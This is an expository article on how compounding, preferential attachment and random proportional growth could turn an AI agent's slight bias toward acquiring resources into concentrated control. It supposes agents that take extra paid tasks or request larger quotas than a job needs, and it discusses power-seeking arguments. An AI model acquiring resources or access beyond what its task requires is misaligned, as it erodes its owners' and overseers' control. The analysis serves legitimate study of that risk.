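# Compounding and Concentration of Resources Held by AI Agents

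## The question and the concepts needed to answer it

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions over many steps, for example by running code, buying services or negotiating with other agents. Some agents can hold or direct resources, such as a budget, a quota of computing time or the right to use certain accounts, and these may help them acquire more. Compounding is growth in which gains are added to the resources that produce later gains. Concentration means that a few holders have most of the resources. The question is whether compounding would turn an AI agent's slight tendency to acquire resources into control of most of them, or whether diminishing returns, competition and newcomers would stop it. Sociologists call this kind of feedback cumulative advantage, and in the 1960s the sociologist Robert Merton used it to explain why well-known scientists gain further recognition. Economists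 have long studied it in personal wealth and the sizes of firms.

In a simple case, 1,000 agents start with equal budgets, so each holds 0.1% of the total. An equal start is plausible; *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2025) discusses giving every agent the same opening sum of a special currency. A cycle is one round of earning and reinvesting, however long that takes. In each cycle, every agent puts its whole budget to work and keeps the proceeds. The budgets of 999 agents grow at the same average rate. The remaining agent's budget grows slightly faster because that agent tends to acquire more. It takes one more paid task where the others would stop, or asks for a larger quota than the job needs. Its acquisitive bias, δ, is the extra average logarithmic growth per cycle that results from this tendency. With δ = 0.01, its budget grows by about 1% per cycle relative to each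 rival's, on average.

If nothing else differs, the biased agent holds about 0.27% of the total after 100 cycles and about 96% after 1,000. These figures are calculated from assumed numbers, and almost every assumption could fail. Returns may shrink as the budget grows. Rivals may copy the agent or share its bias, in which case it does not gain on them. New agents may arrive with new money, owners may withdraw the profits, and luck may outweigh a 1% advantage for a long time.

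### What an agent can hold

An AI agent may hold money, compute, permissions, data and a reputation. In *AI Agent Economics*, Zhang and Shang (2026) count compute credit, access to tasks, permission to use tools and stored state as economic when their allocation changes what an agent can do later. A compute quota compounds if the agent can spend it on work that earns a larger quota, but even a large quota doesn't accumulate if it expires unused at the end of the month.

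Permissions do not add up the way money does, but they can matter more. Zhang and Shang ran small simulated worlds, each with six identical language-model agents that earned "energy" by solving security puzzles and lost some of it every day. In some worlds, the agents elected one agent to assign the scarce puzzles. In others, they held the same election, but the winner had no power and the system assigned the puzzles at random. A combined measure of inequality in task access and energy was 0.085 higher where the winner assigned the puzzles (p = 0.025, over twelve worlds). Most of the difference was in energy, while inequality in the number of tasks assigned barely changed, so control over who did which task led to unequal holdings of energy. Twelve worlds is a small sample, and the effect was more than twice as large among GPT agents as among DeepSeek agents.

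Data and information raise later gains by improving decisions. Classical betting theory ties the growth rate of a bettor's wealth to how much the bettor knows. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025) describes a commercial version in which a firm with proprietary data builds a more capable agent, which attracts more users, who generate more data. Capability also raises later gains. Tomašev and colleagues cite early studies in which the more capable of two negotiating assistants got the better deal for its user. Reputation does so because other parties send more business to an agent with a good record.

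Within the same population, inequality can rise in one resource but not in another. Allison, Long and Krauze (1982), in *Cumulative Advantage and Inequality in Science*, followed cohorts of chemists and biochemists as they aged and found that inequality rose in the number of publications but not in citations to all their earlier publications. Any finding about whether resources concentrate among AI agents therefore needs to specify the resource.

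### Bias, compounding and concentration

People easily run these three together, although each can occur without the others.

A bias toward acquiring resources does little to concentrate them unless the gains compound. Suppose that each of the 1,000 agents receives a fixed wage of 1 unit per cycle, except the biased agent, which extracts 1.01, and that savings earn nothing. The biased agent's share then never exceeds 0.101%, even after a million cycles. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) discusses a real example of a bias toward a resource that does not produce more of itself. Researchers trained a simple agent to open chests with keys, and where keys were plentiful, it collected keys and ignored the chests.

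Resources can also compound without becoming concentrated. If all 1,000 budgets grow by 5% per cycle, they double about every 14 cycles, and each agent still holds 0.1% of the total.

Luck alone can concentrate resources, even among agents without a bias. Volatility, written σ, is the standard deviation of a holder's logarithmic growth in one cycle. If σ is 0.1 and each cycle's luck is independent of the last, the arithmetic of a random walk implies that after 100 cycles about 160 of the 999 unbiased agents hold at least 2.7 times as much as the median agent. δ = 0.01 produces an equally large lead over the same period. In *Entrepreneurs, Chance, and the Deterministic Concentration of Wealth*, Fargione, Lehman and Polasky (2011) model business owners whose rates of return vary by owner and over time, and find that a few owners' share of all wealth eventually approaches 100%.

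Wealth can concentrate even in a fair game. In the trading model of *A Simple Mechanism Causing Wealth Concentration* (2020), 100,000 agents start with equal sums, and wealth condenses even though the rules make each agent's expected change in relative wealth exactly zero. *Self-similar Inequality Dynamics in Biased Competition for a Conserved Resource* (Bartolucci and Bauermann, 2026) models a contest over a fixed total in which larger agents have an advantage. Most agents go bankrupt, although their initial holdings differ by about 1%. The survivors' average holdings rise as a power of time if the advantage grows less than proportionally with size, exponentially if it grows in proportion, and without limit in a finite time if it grows faster than that. "Bias" in the title refers to this advantage and is unrelated to δ, since no agent in the model is keener to acquire than any other.

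Popularity can compound even when the things gaining it are not agents. *Music Lab*, a well-known experiment with human listeners, compared how popular unknown songs became when people could or could not see what others had chosen. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) repeats the design with 13 language models as the listeners and 48 songs. The average Gini coefficient of song popularity (0 for perfect equality, 1 for a single winner) was 0.446 when the models chose independently, 0.706 under weak social influence, and 0.794 under strong influence.

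Concentration can also arise without a bias or compounding, as when an operator assigns half of a company's compute to one agent on the first day. The fact that one agent is far ahead therefore doesn't show why. The cause could be a bias towards acquiring resources, a run of luck, a rule that favours size, or somebody's decision, and a remedy for one of these may not work for another.

### Why some bias is likely

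The usual reason to expect AI agents to lean towards acquiring resources is that resources serve many different goals. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) makes this idea precise by modelling an agent that maximises expected utility and whose utilities are drawn at random, with no outcome favoured over another. The random draw represents the view of an observer who knows nothing about the agent's final goals. A goal is weakly convergent if such an agent is at least as likely to choose the option that serves it as the alternative, strictly convergent if it is more likely to, and absolutely convergent if it is certain to. Power, on Tarsney's main reading, is the range of probability distributions over outcomes that an agent can bring about. An option that keeps all of the agent's existing possibilities and adds some is strictly convergent, and one that widens the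 range in every direction is absolutely convergent. Tarsney names money, energy and compute as resources that might widen it in every direction. He calls that link "a bit more tenuous", because it relies on idealising resources as useful for any end, while most real choices open some possibilities and close others. He also proves that no notion of power can rank every pair of situations and still predict what the random agent will choose. He thinks the convergence results may predict little in a world of many parties, where pursuing power is risky and means giving up other good things. They predict more when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power.

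The 1,000 equal agents are a case with many parties, so Tarsney's argument supports at most a modest expectation of bias at the start. It also gives a reason to doubt that δ stays constant, because an agent that already holds most of the resources is closer to the conditions under which he expects power to be most attractive. This second point is an inference from his result, since he does not model accumulation.

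Many versions of the argument assume that an agent will pursue a resource if the resource would help it reach its goals. Thorstad objects that this does not follow, because agents have several goals and may refuse to sacrifice one to another. The usefulness of a resource also does not determine how far an agent would go to get it. Money would serve many of Thorstad's own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it. He is disputing the claim that AI agents would seek power to a catastrophic degree. A δ of 0.01 requires far less than that, and an agent with ordinary scruples could have it. His objection still matters for δ, because it means that we have to observe what agents do to learn its size and even its sign.

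### Measuring concentration

A holder's share is its fraction of the total, and a top share is the fraction held by the largest one, four or some other number of holders. The Herfindahl index is the sum of the squared shares. For three agents with shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, it is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38. The US Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* uses percentages instead of fractions, so the same figure becomes 3,800 out of a maximum of 10,000. American competition agencies generally regard a market above 1,800 (0.18 in fractions) as highly concentrated, and one between 1,000 and 1,800 as moderately concentrated. They chose these thresholds for judging mergers between firms, so the thresholds are only a rough guide for AI agents.

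CORE Econ's *Unit 2 Unemployment, wages, and inequality* defines the Gini coefficient as half the average difference between all pairs of holders, divided by the mean. Our World in Data's *What is the Gini coefficient?* defines it graphically, using the Lorenz curve, which plots the share of the total held by the poorest 10%, 20% and so on. The coefficient is the area between that curve and the straight line of equality, divided by the whole area under the line. CORE Econ warns that the two versions give different results in small groups. For the three agents above, the pairwise formula gives 0.30 and the Lorenz curve gives 0.20. With 1,000 agents, the difference is negligible.

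Each of these measures loses information by reducing a distribution to one number. The table shows their values, calculated for three hypothetical ways of dividing a total among 1,000 agents.

| Division of the total | Largest share | Top-10 share | Gini | Herfindahl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All hold the same | 0.1% | 1% | 0 | 0.001 |
| One agent holds half, 999 split the rest equally | 50% | 50.5% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
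| 500 agents split everything equally, 500 have nothing | 0.2% | 2% | 0.50 | 0.002 |

A Gini of 0.50 can describe a world with one dominant agent or one in which no agent is close to dominant. The coefficient also barely changes when a single holder first pulls ahead. After 100 cycles of the original case, with δ = 0.01 and no luck, it rises from 0 to about 0.002, whereas luck of σ = 0.1 with no bias raises it to about 0.52. The largest share and the Herfindahl index are better measures of whether one agent ends up with most of the resources, while the Gini is better at showing how many agents have fallen behind.

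*Incentive Pathologies in a Live LLM Agent Arena* (2026) reports a Gini coefficient of about 0.58 for agents' activity scores in a running contest between language-model agents in late October 2026. The top four agents held 49 to 50% of the total and the top ten held more than 92%. Equal division among the arena's 22 seats would give any four agents 18% and any ten 45%. The prediction under test was a Gini above 0.7. The Gini for activity scores, which already included taxes and refunds, was below that threshold, while the Gini for a raw count of the agents' nodes was 0.745. Because there were so few agents, the 95% interval for the activity-score Gini is wide, from 0.41 to 0.72.

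### Agents and their owners

Resources can be spread evenly among agents but concentrated among the people and firms behind them, or the reverse. If one firm owns 600 of the 1,000 equal agents and 400 people own one each, the Herfindahl index is 0.001 among agents, the lowest possible for 1,000 agents, but 0.36 among owners. If instead one agent manages half of all the money on behalf of 100,000 small savers, ownership is widely spread, but a single system decides how to use half of the money.

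Sharp and colleagues are concerned with which people and firms benefit from agents. They separate inequality in whether a person or firm has an agent at all, in how good the agent is, and in how many agents it can run, and they argue that these gaps may multiply one another. They also argue that falling costs could have the opposite effect by giving small firms abilities that once required a large staff. The 1,000-agent case instead concerns which system controls the resources, and that matters most if an agent might use them in ways its owner did not intend. The number of agents also depends on how they are counted, since a thousand running copies of one model could be a thousand holders or one.

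### Evidence that bears on the question

Mathematical models of growth and exchange can show exactly what follows from a stated rule, including how large an advantage has to be to keep growing and which brakes are strong enough to stop it, but they cannot show that AI agents follow the rule. Data on firms, investors and households show how often an early lead has lasted in economies with real competitors, taxes and bankruptcies. However, these holders are people and organisations, which cannot copy themselves and seldom reinvest hourly.

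Simulated societies let researchers vary the rules and watch accumulation from the first step, though the outcome may depend more on the designer's rules than on the agents. Experiments with language-model agents apply such rules to current systems. In *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), for example, agents bet against one another for a shared payout, which tests whether wealth flows to the best informed, as classical theory predicts. Because the experimenter controls the starting positions, a study of this kind can distinguish bias from luck, at least over the short runs that its budget allows. Records of deployed agents, by contrast, show agents handling real money among counterparties that no researcher chose, but they seldom include a comparison group and may omit agents that failed early.

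## Network growth models in which the well connected gain more

Holders often gain resources because others choose them, as when a new customer picks a supplier or a new agent picks a trading partner. The choice may depend on how many others have already picked the same holder. Network growth models describe this kind of compounding. Nodes represent holders, and links represent the customers, partners or citations they have gained.

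The simplest model starts with one node. At each step, a new node is added and links to one existing node, chosen at random with probability proportional to k^γ, where k is the number of links the existing node has. If γ is 0, every node is equally likely to be chosen. If γ is 1, a node with ten links is ten times as likely to gain the next one as a node with a single link, and if γ is 2, it is a hundred times as likely. A new node's own link counts toward its k, so it never starts with a zero chance of being chosen. Links are permanent and nodes never leave, so a node's share of all links can fall only because others gain.

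The rule is much older than its present name, preferential attachment. *Re-inventing Willis*, by Simkin and Roychowdhury, traces it to the 1920s, when the statistician Udny Yule used it to explain why a few biological genera contain very many species. Any species can give rise to another, so a large genus grows faster than a small one. Herbert Simon applied similar reasoning to the words in a book. In his model, the next word is new with a fixed probability, and otherwise it repeats an earlier word, chosen in proportion to how often each has appeared. Derek Price applied Simon's idea to citations between scientific papers and called it cumulative advantage. According to *The structure and function of complex networks*, this was probably the idea's first use for a network. Albert-László Barabási and Réka Albert rediscovered it in 1999 and gave it its current name.

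### What the exponent decides

Krapivsky, Redner and Leyvraz (2000), in *Connectivity of Growing Random Networks*, solved the model for every γ by tracking N_k, the average number of nodes with exactly k links after t arrivals. It changes according to

dN_k/dt = [(k−1)^γ N_(k−1) − k^γ N_k] / M, plus 1 when k = 1,

where M is the sum of all the nodes' weights. The first term counts nodes that had k−1 links and have just gained another. The second counts nodes that had k links and have moved up to k+1. The final 1 is the newcomer, which always enters with one link. The solution changes character at γ = 1.

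When γ is below 1, the number of nodes with k links falls as a stretched exponential, roughly as exp(−c·k^(1−γ)), where c is a constant. Popular nodes still gain links faster than unpopular ones, but nodes with very many links are extremely rare. The largest node's number of links grows only as a power of the logarithm of t.

When the exponent is exactly 1, the fraction of nodes with k links is 4/[k(k+1)(k+2)]. Two thirds of all nodes have one link, a sixth have two, and for large k the fraction falls as 1/k³. This is a power law, which allows far larger nodes than a stretched exponential does. Highly connected nodes tend to be old. Krapivsky and colleagues derive a formula for the typical age of a node with k links, which implies that a node with 100 links typically arrived among the first 0.1% of all nodes. Even the oldest nodes' share of all links shrinks towards zero, because their links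 grow as the square root of t while the total grows as t.

When γ is above 1, a single node ends up linked to nearly all the others, which is an extreme form of condensation. If γ exceeds 2, there is a positive chance that the first node takes every link. If it has taken all N links so far, its weight is N^γ and the other N nodes have a weight of 1 each, so it gains the next link with probability N^γ/(N + N^γ). The product of these probabilities over all N is zero when γ is 2 or less and positive when γ is greater than 2. At γ = 3, the product is about 27%.

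The table gives the expected size of the largest node after a million arrivals. Krapivsky and colleagues' formulas for how this size scales give estimates of about 190 links at γ = 0.5 and 1,000 at γ = 1, but they omit constant factors. The table's figures are therefore calculated from the full solution, except the last, which uses only the solution's leading term.

| Exponent γ | Links of the largest node | Share of all links |
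|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 20 | 0.002% |
| 0.5 | about 50 | 0.005% |
| 0.8 | about 170 | 0.02% |
| 1 | about 1,400 | 0.14% |
| 1.5 | about 998,000 | 99.8% |

The break at 1 is easiest to explain with a version of the model that runs in continuous time. *Connectivity transitions in networks with super-linear preferential attachment* (Oliveira and Spencer, 2005) uses this version to prove the results for γ above 1. Each node waits a random time for its next link, and the wait averages 1/k^γ for a node with k links. This makes each node's chance of gaining the next link the same as in the original model. The average time a node needs to gain infinitely many links is therefore 1 + 1/2^γ + 1/3^γ + …, which is infinite if γ is 1 or less. If γ is greater than 1, the sum is finite (about 1.64 at γ = 2), and one node gains infinitely many links in a finite time, while every other node still has finitely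 many.

In Oliveira and Spencer's proof, every early node has some chance of winning, so the winner need not be the best node or the first. *Sublinear multi-type preferential attachment* (2026) also describes the winner as random. *Preferential Attachment as a Simpliciality-Enforcing Mechanism in Hypergraphs* (2026) finds the same threshold in networks whose links join more than two nodes at once, with a single hub holding a lasting fraction of the links once the exponent passes 1.

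When two agents with one link each compete for all future links under γ = 2, one is certain to take nearly everything, even if neither has an acquisitive bias. If one has a slight bias that keeps its weight 1% higher than its links alone would give it, its chance of winning rises only from 50% to about 50.5%, because the first few links largely decide the winner, and those depend mostly on luck.

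### The treatment of newcomers

At γ = 1, the outcome depends on details that would make little difference at other values of γ. In *Organization of Growing Random Networks*, Krapivsky and Redner give nodes with only one link a weight of a, and keep the weight of every other node equal to its number of links, k. The number of nodes with k links then falls as k to the power −(3 + √(1+8a))/2. In the usual case, a = 1, the exponent is −3 and the largest of a million nodes has about 1,400 links. With a = 3, which triples the usual weight of one-link nodes, the exponent is −4 and the largest node has about 230 links. With a = 0.1, the exponent is about −2.2 and the largest node has roughly 30,000 links. (The node sizes are calculated from their solution.) Lowering a from 3 to 0.1 directly changes only the weight of the smallest nodes, but it makes the largest node more than a hundred times larger.

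Albert and Barabási's *Statistical Mechanics of Complex Networks* reviews measurements in which nodes without links still attract some, and describes models that add a constant "initial attractiveness" to every node's weight. The distribution of links still follows a power law, but a larger constant makes highly connected nodes rarer. In a market of agents, the constant would correspond to customers sometimes trying a supplier with no record.

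### Why the exponent is hard to measure

Researchers can estimate γ directly from dated records by counting each node's links at one time, then comparing how many links were gained over a short period by nodes that started with different numbers of links. Albert and Barabási report values of about 1 for scientific citations and the Internet, and 0.8 ± 0.1 for collaborations between neuroscientists and between film actors.

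These values lie close to the point where the model's behaviour changes, and in a range where researchers can learn little from a snapshot of the network. Krapivsky and colleagues warn that it is difficult to distinguish exponents between about 0.8 and 1, or even to tell a power law from a stretched exponential. By their formulas, about 0.3% of nodes have exactly ten links at either γ = 0.8 or γ = 1, although the largest node has eight times as many links at γ = 1. Their example is a set of 783,339 papers with 6.7 million citations, in which the most cited paper had 8,904. That maximum is equally consistent with a γ of about 0.86 and with a linear rule whose power-law exponent is about 2.5.

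Exponents slightly above 1 cause a worse problem, because the condensation they imply can take extremely long to appear. A growth model with γ of about 1.15 reproduced the Internet's structure very well, including its power law, although in theory such a network should end up dominated by hubs. In *Scale-free networks as preasymptotic regimes of superlinear preferential attachment*, Krapivsky and Krioukov (2008) argue that this is because no real network is anywhere near large enough to show the final state.

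They measured how far the network is from that state when each newcomer makes two links. In the final state, two hubs are linked to almost everyone and almost all other nodes have exactly two links, so nodes with three links should be extremely rare. At γ = 1.15, three-link nodes would still make up about 12% of a network of 10^10 nodes, and reducing them to 1% would take 10^17 nodes. With one link per newcomer, the network approaches the final state sooner, and 10^8 nodes would be enough for the same 1%. The 99.8% in the table is therefore for γ = 1.5, and a million arrivals at γ = 1.15 would not produce a figure close to it.

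Krapivsky and Krioukov's result makes a stable-looking power law less reassuring. A population of agents could have many large holders and no dominant one while following a rule that eventually leads to domination. They ask whether the distribution of personal wealth might be in such a state, but leave the question open. The threat is less pressing, however, because an outcome that requires 10^17 participants has little bearing on any real population.

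In their two-link version, two hubs form instead of one. A newcomer may not link to the same node twice, so once one hub dominates, the second link has to go elsewhere. If each newcomer makes m links, m hubs form. By analogy, a rule that made every customer use at least two suppliers would turn a monopoly into a duopoly, but it would not spread business widely.

There is some reason to expect γ above 1 to be uncommon. Preferential attachment can arise without newcomers knowing how many links every node has, knowledge that would be implausible in a large network. In *Sublinear but Never Superlinear Preferential Attachment by Local Network Growth*, Gabel and Redner (2012) examine a rule in which a newcomer picks an existing node at random. Half the time it links to that node, and otherwise it links to the node that the first one chose on its own arrival. A node with k links has k−1 followers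 that can pass newcomers on to it, and it can also be picked directly, so its total chance of gaining a link is exactly proportional to k, which means γ = 1.

Gabel and Redner show that modified versions of the rule can give an exponent γ below 1, and they argue that no local rule of this type can give a γ above 1. A node can receive a newcomer only through nodes near it, and the number of those nodes cannot keep growing faster than the number of its links, because it would eventually exceed the size of the network. They suggest that this explains why few real networks have γ above 1. The argument does not cover choosers with global information. Language-model agents might choose partners by consulting a public ranking that puts the most popular agents first, and this could in principle push γ above 1.

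### Nodes that differ in fitness

The nodes so far have differed only in age and luck. An acquisitive bias would be a lasting difference between them. Its closest counterpart in these models is fitness, an intrinsic quality that affects a node's chance of gaining a link. In *Bose-Einstein condensation in complex networks*, Bianconi and Barabási keep γ = 1 but make each node's chance proportional to its fitness times its number of links. Their examples of fitness include the quality of a company's products and the importance of a paper's findings.

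By time t, a node that arrived at time t₀ has about (t/t₀)^f links for each link it started with, where f is proportional to its fitness. If all nodes are equally fit, f is ½ for everyone and the oldest nodes lead. If fitness varies, a fitter late arrival can overtake older nodes. For example, if the first node has f = 0.4 and the hundredth has f = 0.6, the first starts far ahead, but both have about 250 links once a million nodes have arrived, and the younger one stays ahead after that.

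A node can overtake all the others without holding most of the links. As long as f stays below 1, a node's links grow more slowly than the network's total, so even the fittest node's share tends to zero. Bianconi and Barabási call this the fit-get-rich phase and distinguish it from a condensed phase, in which the fittest node's share does not tend to zero as the network grows.

The distribution of fitness among newcomers determines the phase. Scale fitness so that its highest possible value is 1, and let ρ(η) be the density of newcomers with fitness η. Condensation occurs when

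∫ ρ(η) · η/(1−η) dη < 1.

The integral is the largest fraction of new links that nodes below the very top can absorb. If it is less than 1, the remaining links go to the top. The factor η/(1−η) is very large for nodes whose fitness is just below the maximum, so having many such nodes makes the integral large and prevents condensation. For a density proportional to (1−η)^λ, which thins out towards the maximum more quickly as λ rises, the integral equals 1/λ, so condensation requires λ > 1. With λ = 2, half of the new links go to the top. With fitness spread evenly from 0 to 1 (λ = 0), the integral is infinite and there is no condensation.

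In this model, the best node can dominate only if few newcomers are nearly as good. Bianconi and Barabási described Microsoft's hold on the operating system market as a likely case of condensation, but did not settle whether the World Wide Web was one.

The weakest step in their argument is the claim that a single node keeps the links that go to the top of the fitness range. Their calculation establishes only how many links go there. For the claim that one node keeps them, they rely on simulations with up to 100,000 nodes, in which the leading node's share stayed constant as the network grew. If fitness varies continuously, fitter nodes will occasionally join, and the leader may change even while the fittest nodes' combined share stays the same.

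In *Condensation phase transition in nonlinear fitness networks*, Su, Zhang and Zhang (2011) simulated networks that combine differences in fitness with an exponent above 1. The fittest node tended to gain the most links when differences in fitness were large, and an early node tended to do so when the exponent was high. The runs had only 1,000 steps, so they are limited evidence about very large networks, but the result is consistent with the calculation above, in which luck mattered far more than a 1% advantage.

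### How newcomers dilute a small advantage

A two-type version of the fitness model shows what a slight advantage is worth. Suppose that a fraction p of newcomers belong to a biased type with fitness 1+ε, and that all the others have fitness 1. Let x be the biased type's share of all holdings, counting each link once for each of the two nodes it joins. Every arrival adds two units of holdings. One belongs to the newcomer itself, and is in the biased type's hands with probability p. The other belongs to the node that the newcomer chose, which is of the biased type with probability (1+ε)x/(1+εx). In the long run the share settles where

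2x = p + (1+ε)x/(1+εx).

The following results are calculated from this equation, not taken from a published study. With p = 0.1%, the same proportion as one biased agent among 1,000, the type would hold 0.1% if it had no advantage. A 1% fitness advantage raises its share to about 0.101%, a 50% advantage to about 0.2%, doubled fitness to about 2.3%, and tripled fitness to about 25%. These shares are for the whole type, which would have about 1,000 members after a million arrivals.

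The small advantage has little effect because half of all new holdings go to newcomers, whatever the existing nodes do. An ordinary node grows only half as fast as the total, so its share always shrinks. A 1% advantage slows this shrinkage only slightly. Members of a rare type grow faster than the total only if their fitness is more than twice the ordinary level.

The figure of one half is a feature of this particular model. Hashimoto (2015), in *Growth fluctuation in preferential attachment dynamics*, points out that Barabási and Albert's network is a special case of Simon's word model, the one in which half of all additions are new words. In the general case, newcomers receive a fraction q of everything added, and the equation becomes

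x = qp + (1−q)(1+ε)x/(1+εx).

A rare biased type can then reach a large share only if (1−q)(1+ε) is greater than 1. For small values, this means the type's advantage ε must exceed q. The table shows the type's long-run share, again with p = 0.1%.

| Relative fitness | q = 50% | q = 10% | q = 1% | q = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 0.101% | 0.11% | 2.7% | 90% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 80% | 98% | 99.8% |
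| 3 | 25% | 85% | 98.5% | 99.9% |

The effect of the same 1% advantage ranges from negligible to decisive across the columns, depending on q, the share of new money, compute or business that goes to new agents. For AI agents, q could differ greatly from one resource to another. A marketplace where anyone can launch an agent might have a high q for customers, while a company that allocates its compute to agents it already runs might have a q near zero for compute.

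A relative fitness of 1.01 is a much smaller advantage than δ = 0.01, because fitness multiplies a holder's rate of growth, while δ is added to its growth in every cycle. If ordinary budgets grow by 5% per cycle, a fitness of 1.01 is equivalent to a δ of only about 0.0005, and δ = 0.01 corresponds to a fitness of about 1.2. At that growth rate, the standard biased agent would gain share if newcomers received less than about 17% of all new resources, and lose share if they received more. With a fitness of 1.01 and q = 0.1%, the biased type's share would approach the 90% in the table, but so slowly that total holdings would have to grow by a factor of more than 10^300 for it to get halfway there.

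In a closed population, no newcomers arrive to offset a holder's advantage. With q = 0 and γ = 1, a biased holder's share rises towards 100% however small its advantage, although this may take very long. In 1907 the mathematician Andrei Markov studied the case in which nobody has an advantage, using an urn that starts with one white and one black ball. Each time someone draws a ball, they return it with another of the same colour. As Simkin and Roychowdhury explain, every final proportion of white balls is equally likely. The proportion settles down as the urn fills, at a level set mostly by the first few draws. One colour can therefore keep a lead of 90% to 10% without any advantage, and no new colours arrive to reduce it.

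## Random proportional growth and where Pareto tails come from

In network growth models, holders gain one link at a time, and a large holder's luck averages out over many small gains. But a good or bad cycle multiplies all of a reinvested budget. Models of this kind of growth usually start from Gibrat's law, which Robert Gibrat applied to firm sizes in 1931. Under this law, the distribution of growth rates is the same at every size, so a budget of 10,000 is as likely to grow by 10% in a cycle as a budget of 100. Gabaix (2009), in *Power Laws in Economics and Finance*, splits the law into a claim about average growth and a claim about its variance, either of which can hold without the other.

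Let a be the factor by which a budget w grows in one cycle. After t cycles,

ln w_t = ln w_0 + ln a_1 + ln a_2 + … + ln a_t,

so the logarithm of the budget follows a random walk. Beare and Toda (2017), in *Geometrically stopped Markovian random growth processes and Pareto tails*, recount Gibrat's reasoning. If many shocks affect size, each is small compared with their total, and their relative effect does not depend on size, then the central limit theorem makes log size approximately normal. Size itself is then lognormal.

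This distribution never stabilizes, because the variance of log size, σ²t, grows without limit. With σ = 0.1, a holder one standard deviation above the median has 7.4 times the median after 400 cycles and about 22,000 times after 10,000. The economist Michał Kalecki raised this problem in 1945. To produce a stable distribution, a model needs something more than proportional growth.

### What makes the spread settle

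Sornette and Cont, in *Convergent multiplicative processes repelled from zero*, show that two conditions are enough to produce a Pareto tail. The average log growth of holdings must be negative relative to some benchmark, and something must keep holdings from becoming too small. The benchmark could be the base budget that owners give each agent. Every agent's budget may be rising, as long as reinvested money typically grows more slowly than the base budget. The gap in log growth per cycle is denoted m. Relative to the base budget, a holder's log budget drifts down towards a barrier, bounces off it, and occasionally rises far above it.

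The barrier can take several forms. An owner might top up any agent whose budget falls below a minimum, or retire agents at random and launch new ones with a standard budget. Or each agent might receive some income that doesn't depend on what it already holds. This last case is a Kesten process, after the mathematician Harry Kesten, who analysed it in 1973:

w' = a·w + b,

where w' is next cycle's budget and b is the additive income. For a poor agent, b is a large part of the budget and lifts it quickly. For a rich agent, b is negligible and growth is almost purely proportional. According to *Gibrat's law for cities* (2009), even an arbitrarily small positive b eventually replaces the lognormal with a Pareto tail.

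In a Pareto tail, the fraction of holders above size w falls as w to the power −α, so a smaller α means more concentration. (The linear network model, in which the fraction of nodes with exactly k links falls as 1/k³, has α = 2, because the fraction with more than k links falls as 1/k².)

### The tail exponent

*Zipf's law before the monetary economy and written administration* (2026), a study of the volumes of ancient Japanese burial mounds, uses a simple Kesten process that shows how a Pareto tail arises. Each period, a unit either survives and grows by a fixed factor or collapses, and a steady income, such as a harvest, lets it start again. Suppose half of all units survive each period and survivors double in size. A run of n doublings multiplies a unit's size by 2^n and has probability 1/2^n. Units twice as large are therefore half as common, and α is 1. Troude and Sornette (2025) explain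 the general case in the same way in *Non-Normal Eigenvector Amplification in Multi-Dimensional Kesten Processes*. Holdings grow exponentially with the length of a lucky run, while the probability of the run falls exponentially, and together these produce a power law.

To find α in general, suppose that for large x the fraction of holders above x is C·x^(−α), where C is a constant. A holder will be above x next cycle if its current holdings exceed x/a. Averaging over a, the fraction above x next cycle is

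E[C·(x/a)^(−α)] = C·x^(−α)·E[a^α].

In a steady state, this must equal the fraction above x now, which requires

E[a^α] = 1.

Gabaix traces this condition to the 1937 dissertation of the economist David Champernowne. The condition does not include the additive income b. *Speculation and Power Law* (2016) points out that the tail depends only on the multiplier a, which must sometimes exceed 1 because lucky runs of growth create the tail.

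If a is lognormal with mean log growth −m and volatility σ, then E[a^α] = exp(−mα + σ²α²/2). This equals 1 when

α = 2m/σ².

A larger m pulls the rich back towards the rest and makes the tail thinner, while a larger σ spreads holdings out and makes the tail fatter.

If each agent retires with probability d per cycle and is replaced by a new agent with a standard budget, Beare and Toda's result becomes (1−d)·E[a^α] = 1. With σ = 0.1 and no drift relative to that standard budget, retiring 2% of agents per cycle gives an α of about 2.0, and retiring 1% gives 1.4. α falls to 1 at 0.5%, and at lower retirement rates average holdings grow without limit.

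### How a small change in growth doubles the top share

The table applies these formulas to assumed numbers, with σ = 0.1 throughout. The fourth column assumes a pure Pareto distribution, in which the power law holds from the smallest holder to the largest and the top 1% hold 0.01^(1−1/α) of the total. With a steady additive income, only the upper tail follows a power law, so the last column gives the top 1% share computed from that model's full distribution, using a continuous-time approximation.

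| m | Additive income per cycle, as a share of average holdings | α | Top 1% share, pure Pareto | Top 1% share, steady income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0100 | 0.50% | 2.0 | 10% | 14% |
| 0.0075 | 0.25% | 1.5 | 22% | 27% |
| 0.0060 | 0.10% | 1.2 | 46% | 51% |
| 0.0051 | 0.01% | 1.02 | 91% | 92% |

Between the second and third rows, m falls by 0.0015, or 0.15 percentage points of growth per cycle, and the top share roughly doubles. These figures are for a very large population in its steady state. In most snapshots of 1,000 agents, the ten largest would hold a smaller share.

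A mild acquisitive bias in every agent could cause the same fall in m. If all 1,000 agents had a δ of 0.0015 while the base budget grew as before, no agent would gain on the others on average. Concentration would still rise, because reinvested money would grow faster relative to the income that lifts the poorest agents.

If only one agent has this bias, its α is 1.2 while everyone else's is 1.5. It is about eight times as likely as any other agent to hold at least a thousand times the minimum, though the chance is only about 1 in 4,000. The standard δ of 0.01 has a more serious effect because it exceeds m = 0.0075. The biased agent's log budget then drifts upwards by 0.0025 per cycle instead of downwards, so its holdings have no steady state and the additive income no longer limits its lead.

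### The additive term for AI agents

For AI agents, b would include a base budget or compute quota that arrives every cycle, and wages from tasks open to agents regardless of their balance. Deploying new agents has a similar effect, since each brings a starting budget. A quota that rises in proportion to an agent's past earnings belongs in a instead.

As b shrinks relative to reinvested gains, α falls towards 1. In the steady-income model, α is approximately 1 + 2h/σ², where h is the additive income per cycle as a share of average holdings and σ² is the variance of growth. With σ = 0.1, the top 1% hold less than 15% of the total if income per cycle is 0.5% of average holdings, but over 90% if it is 0.01%.

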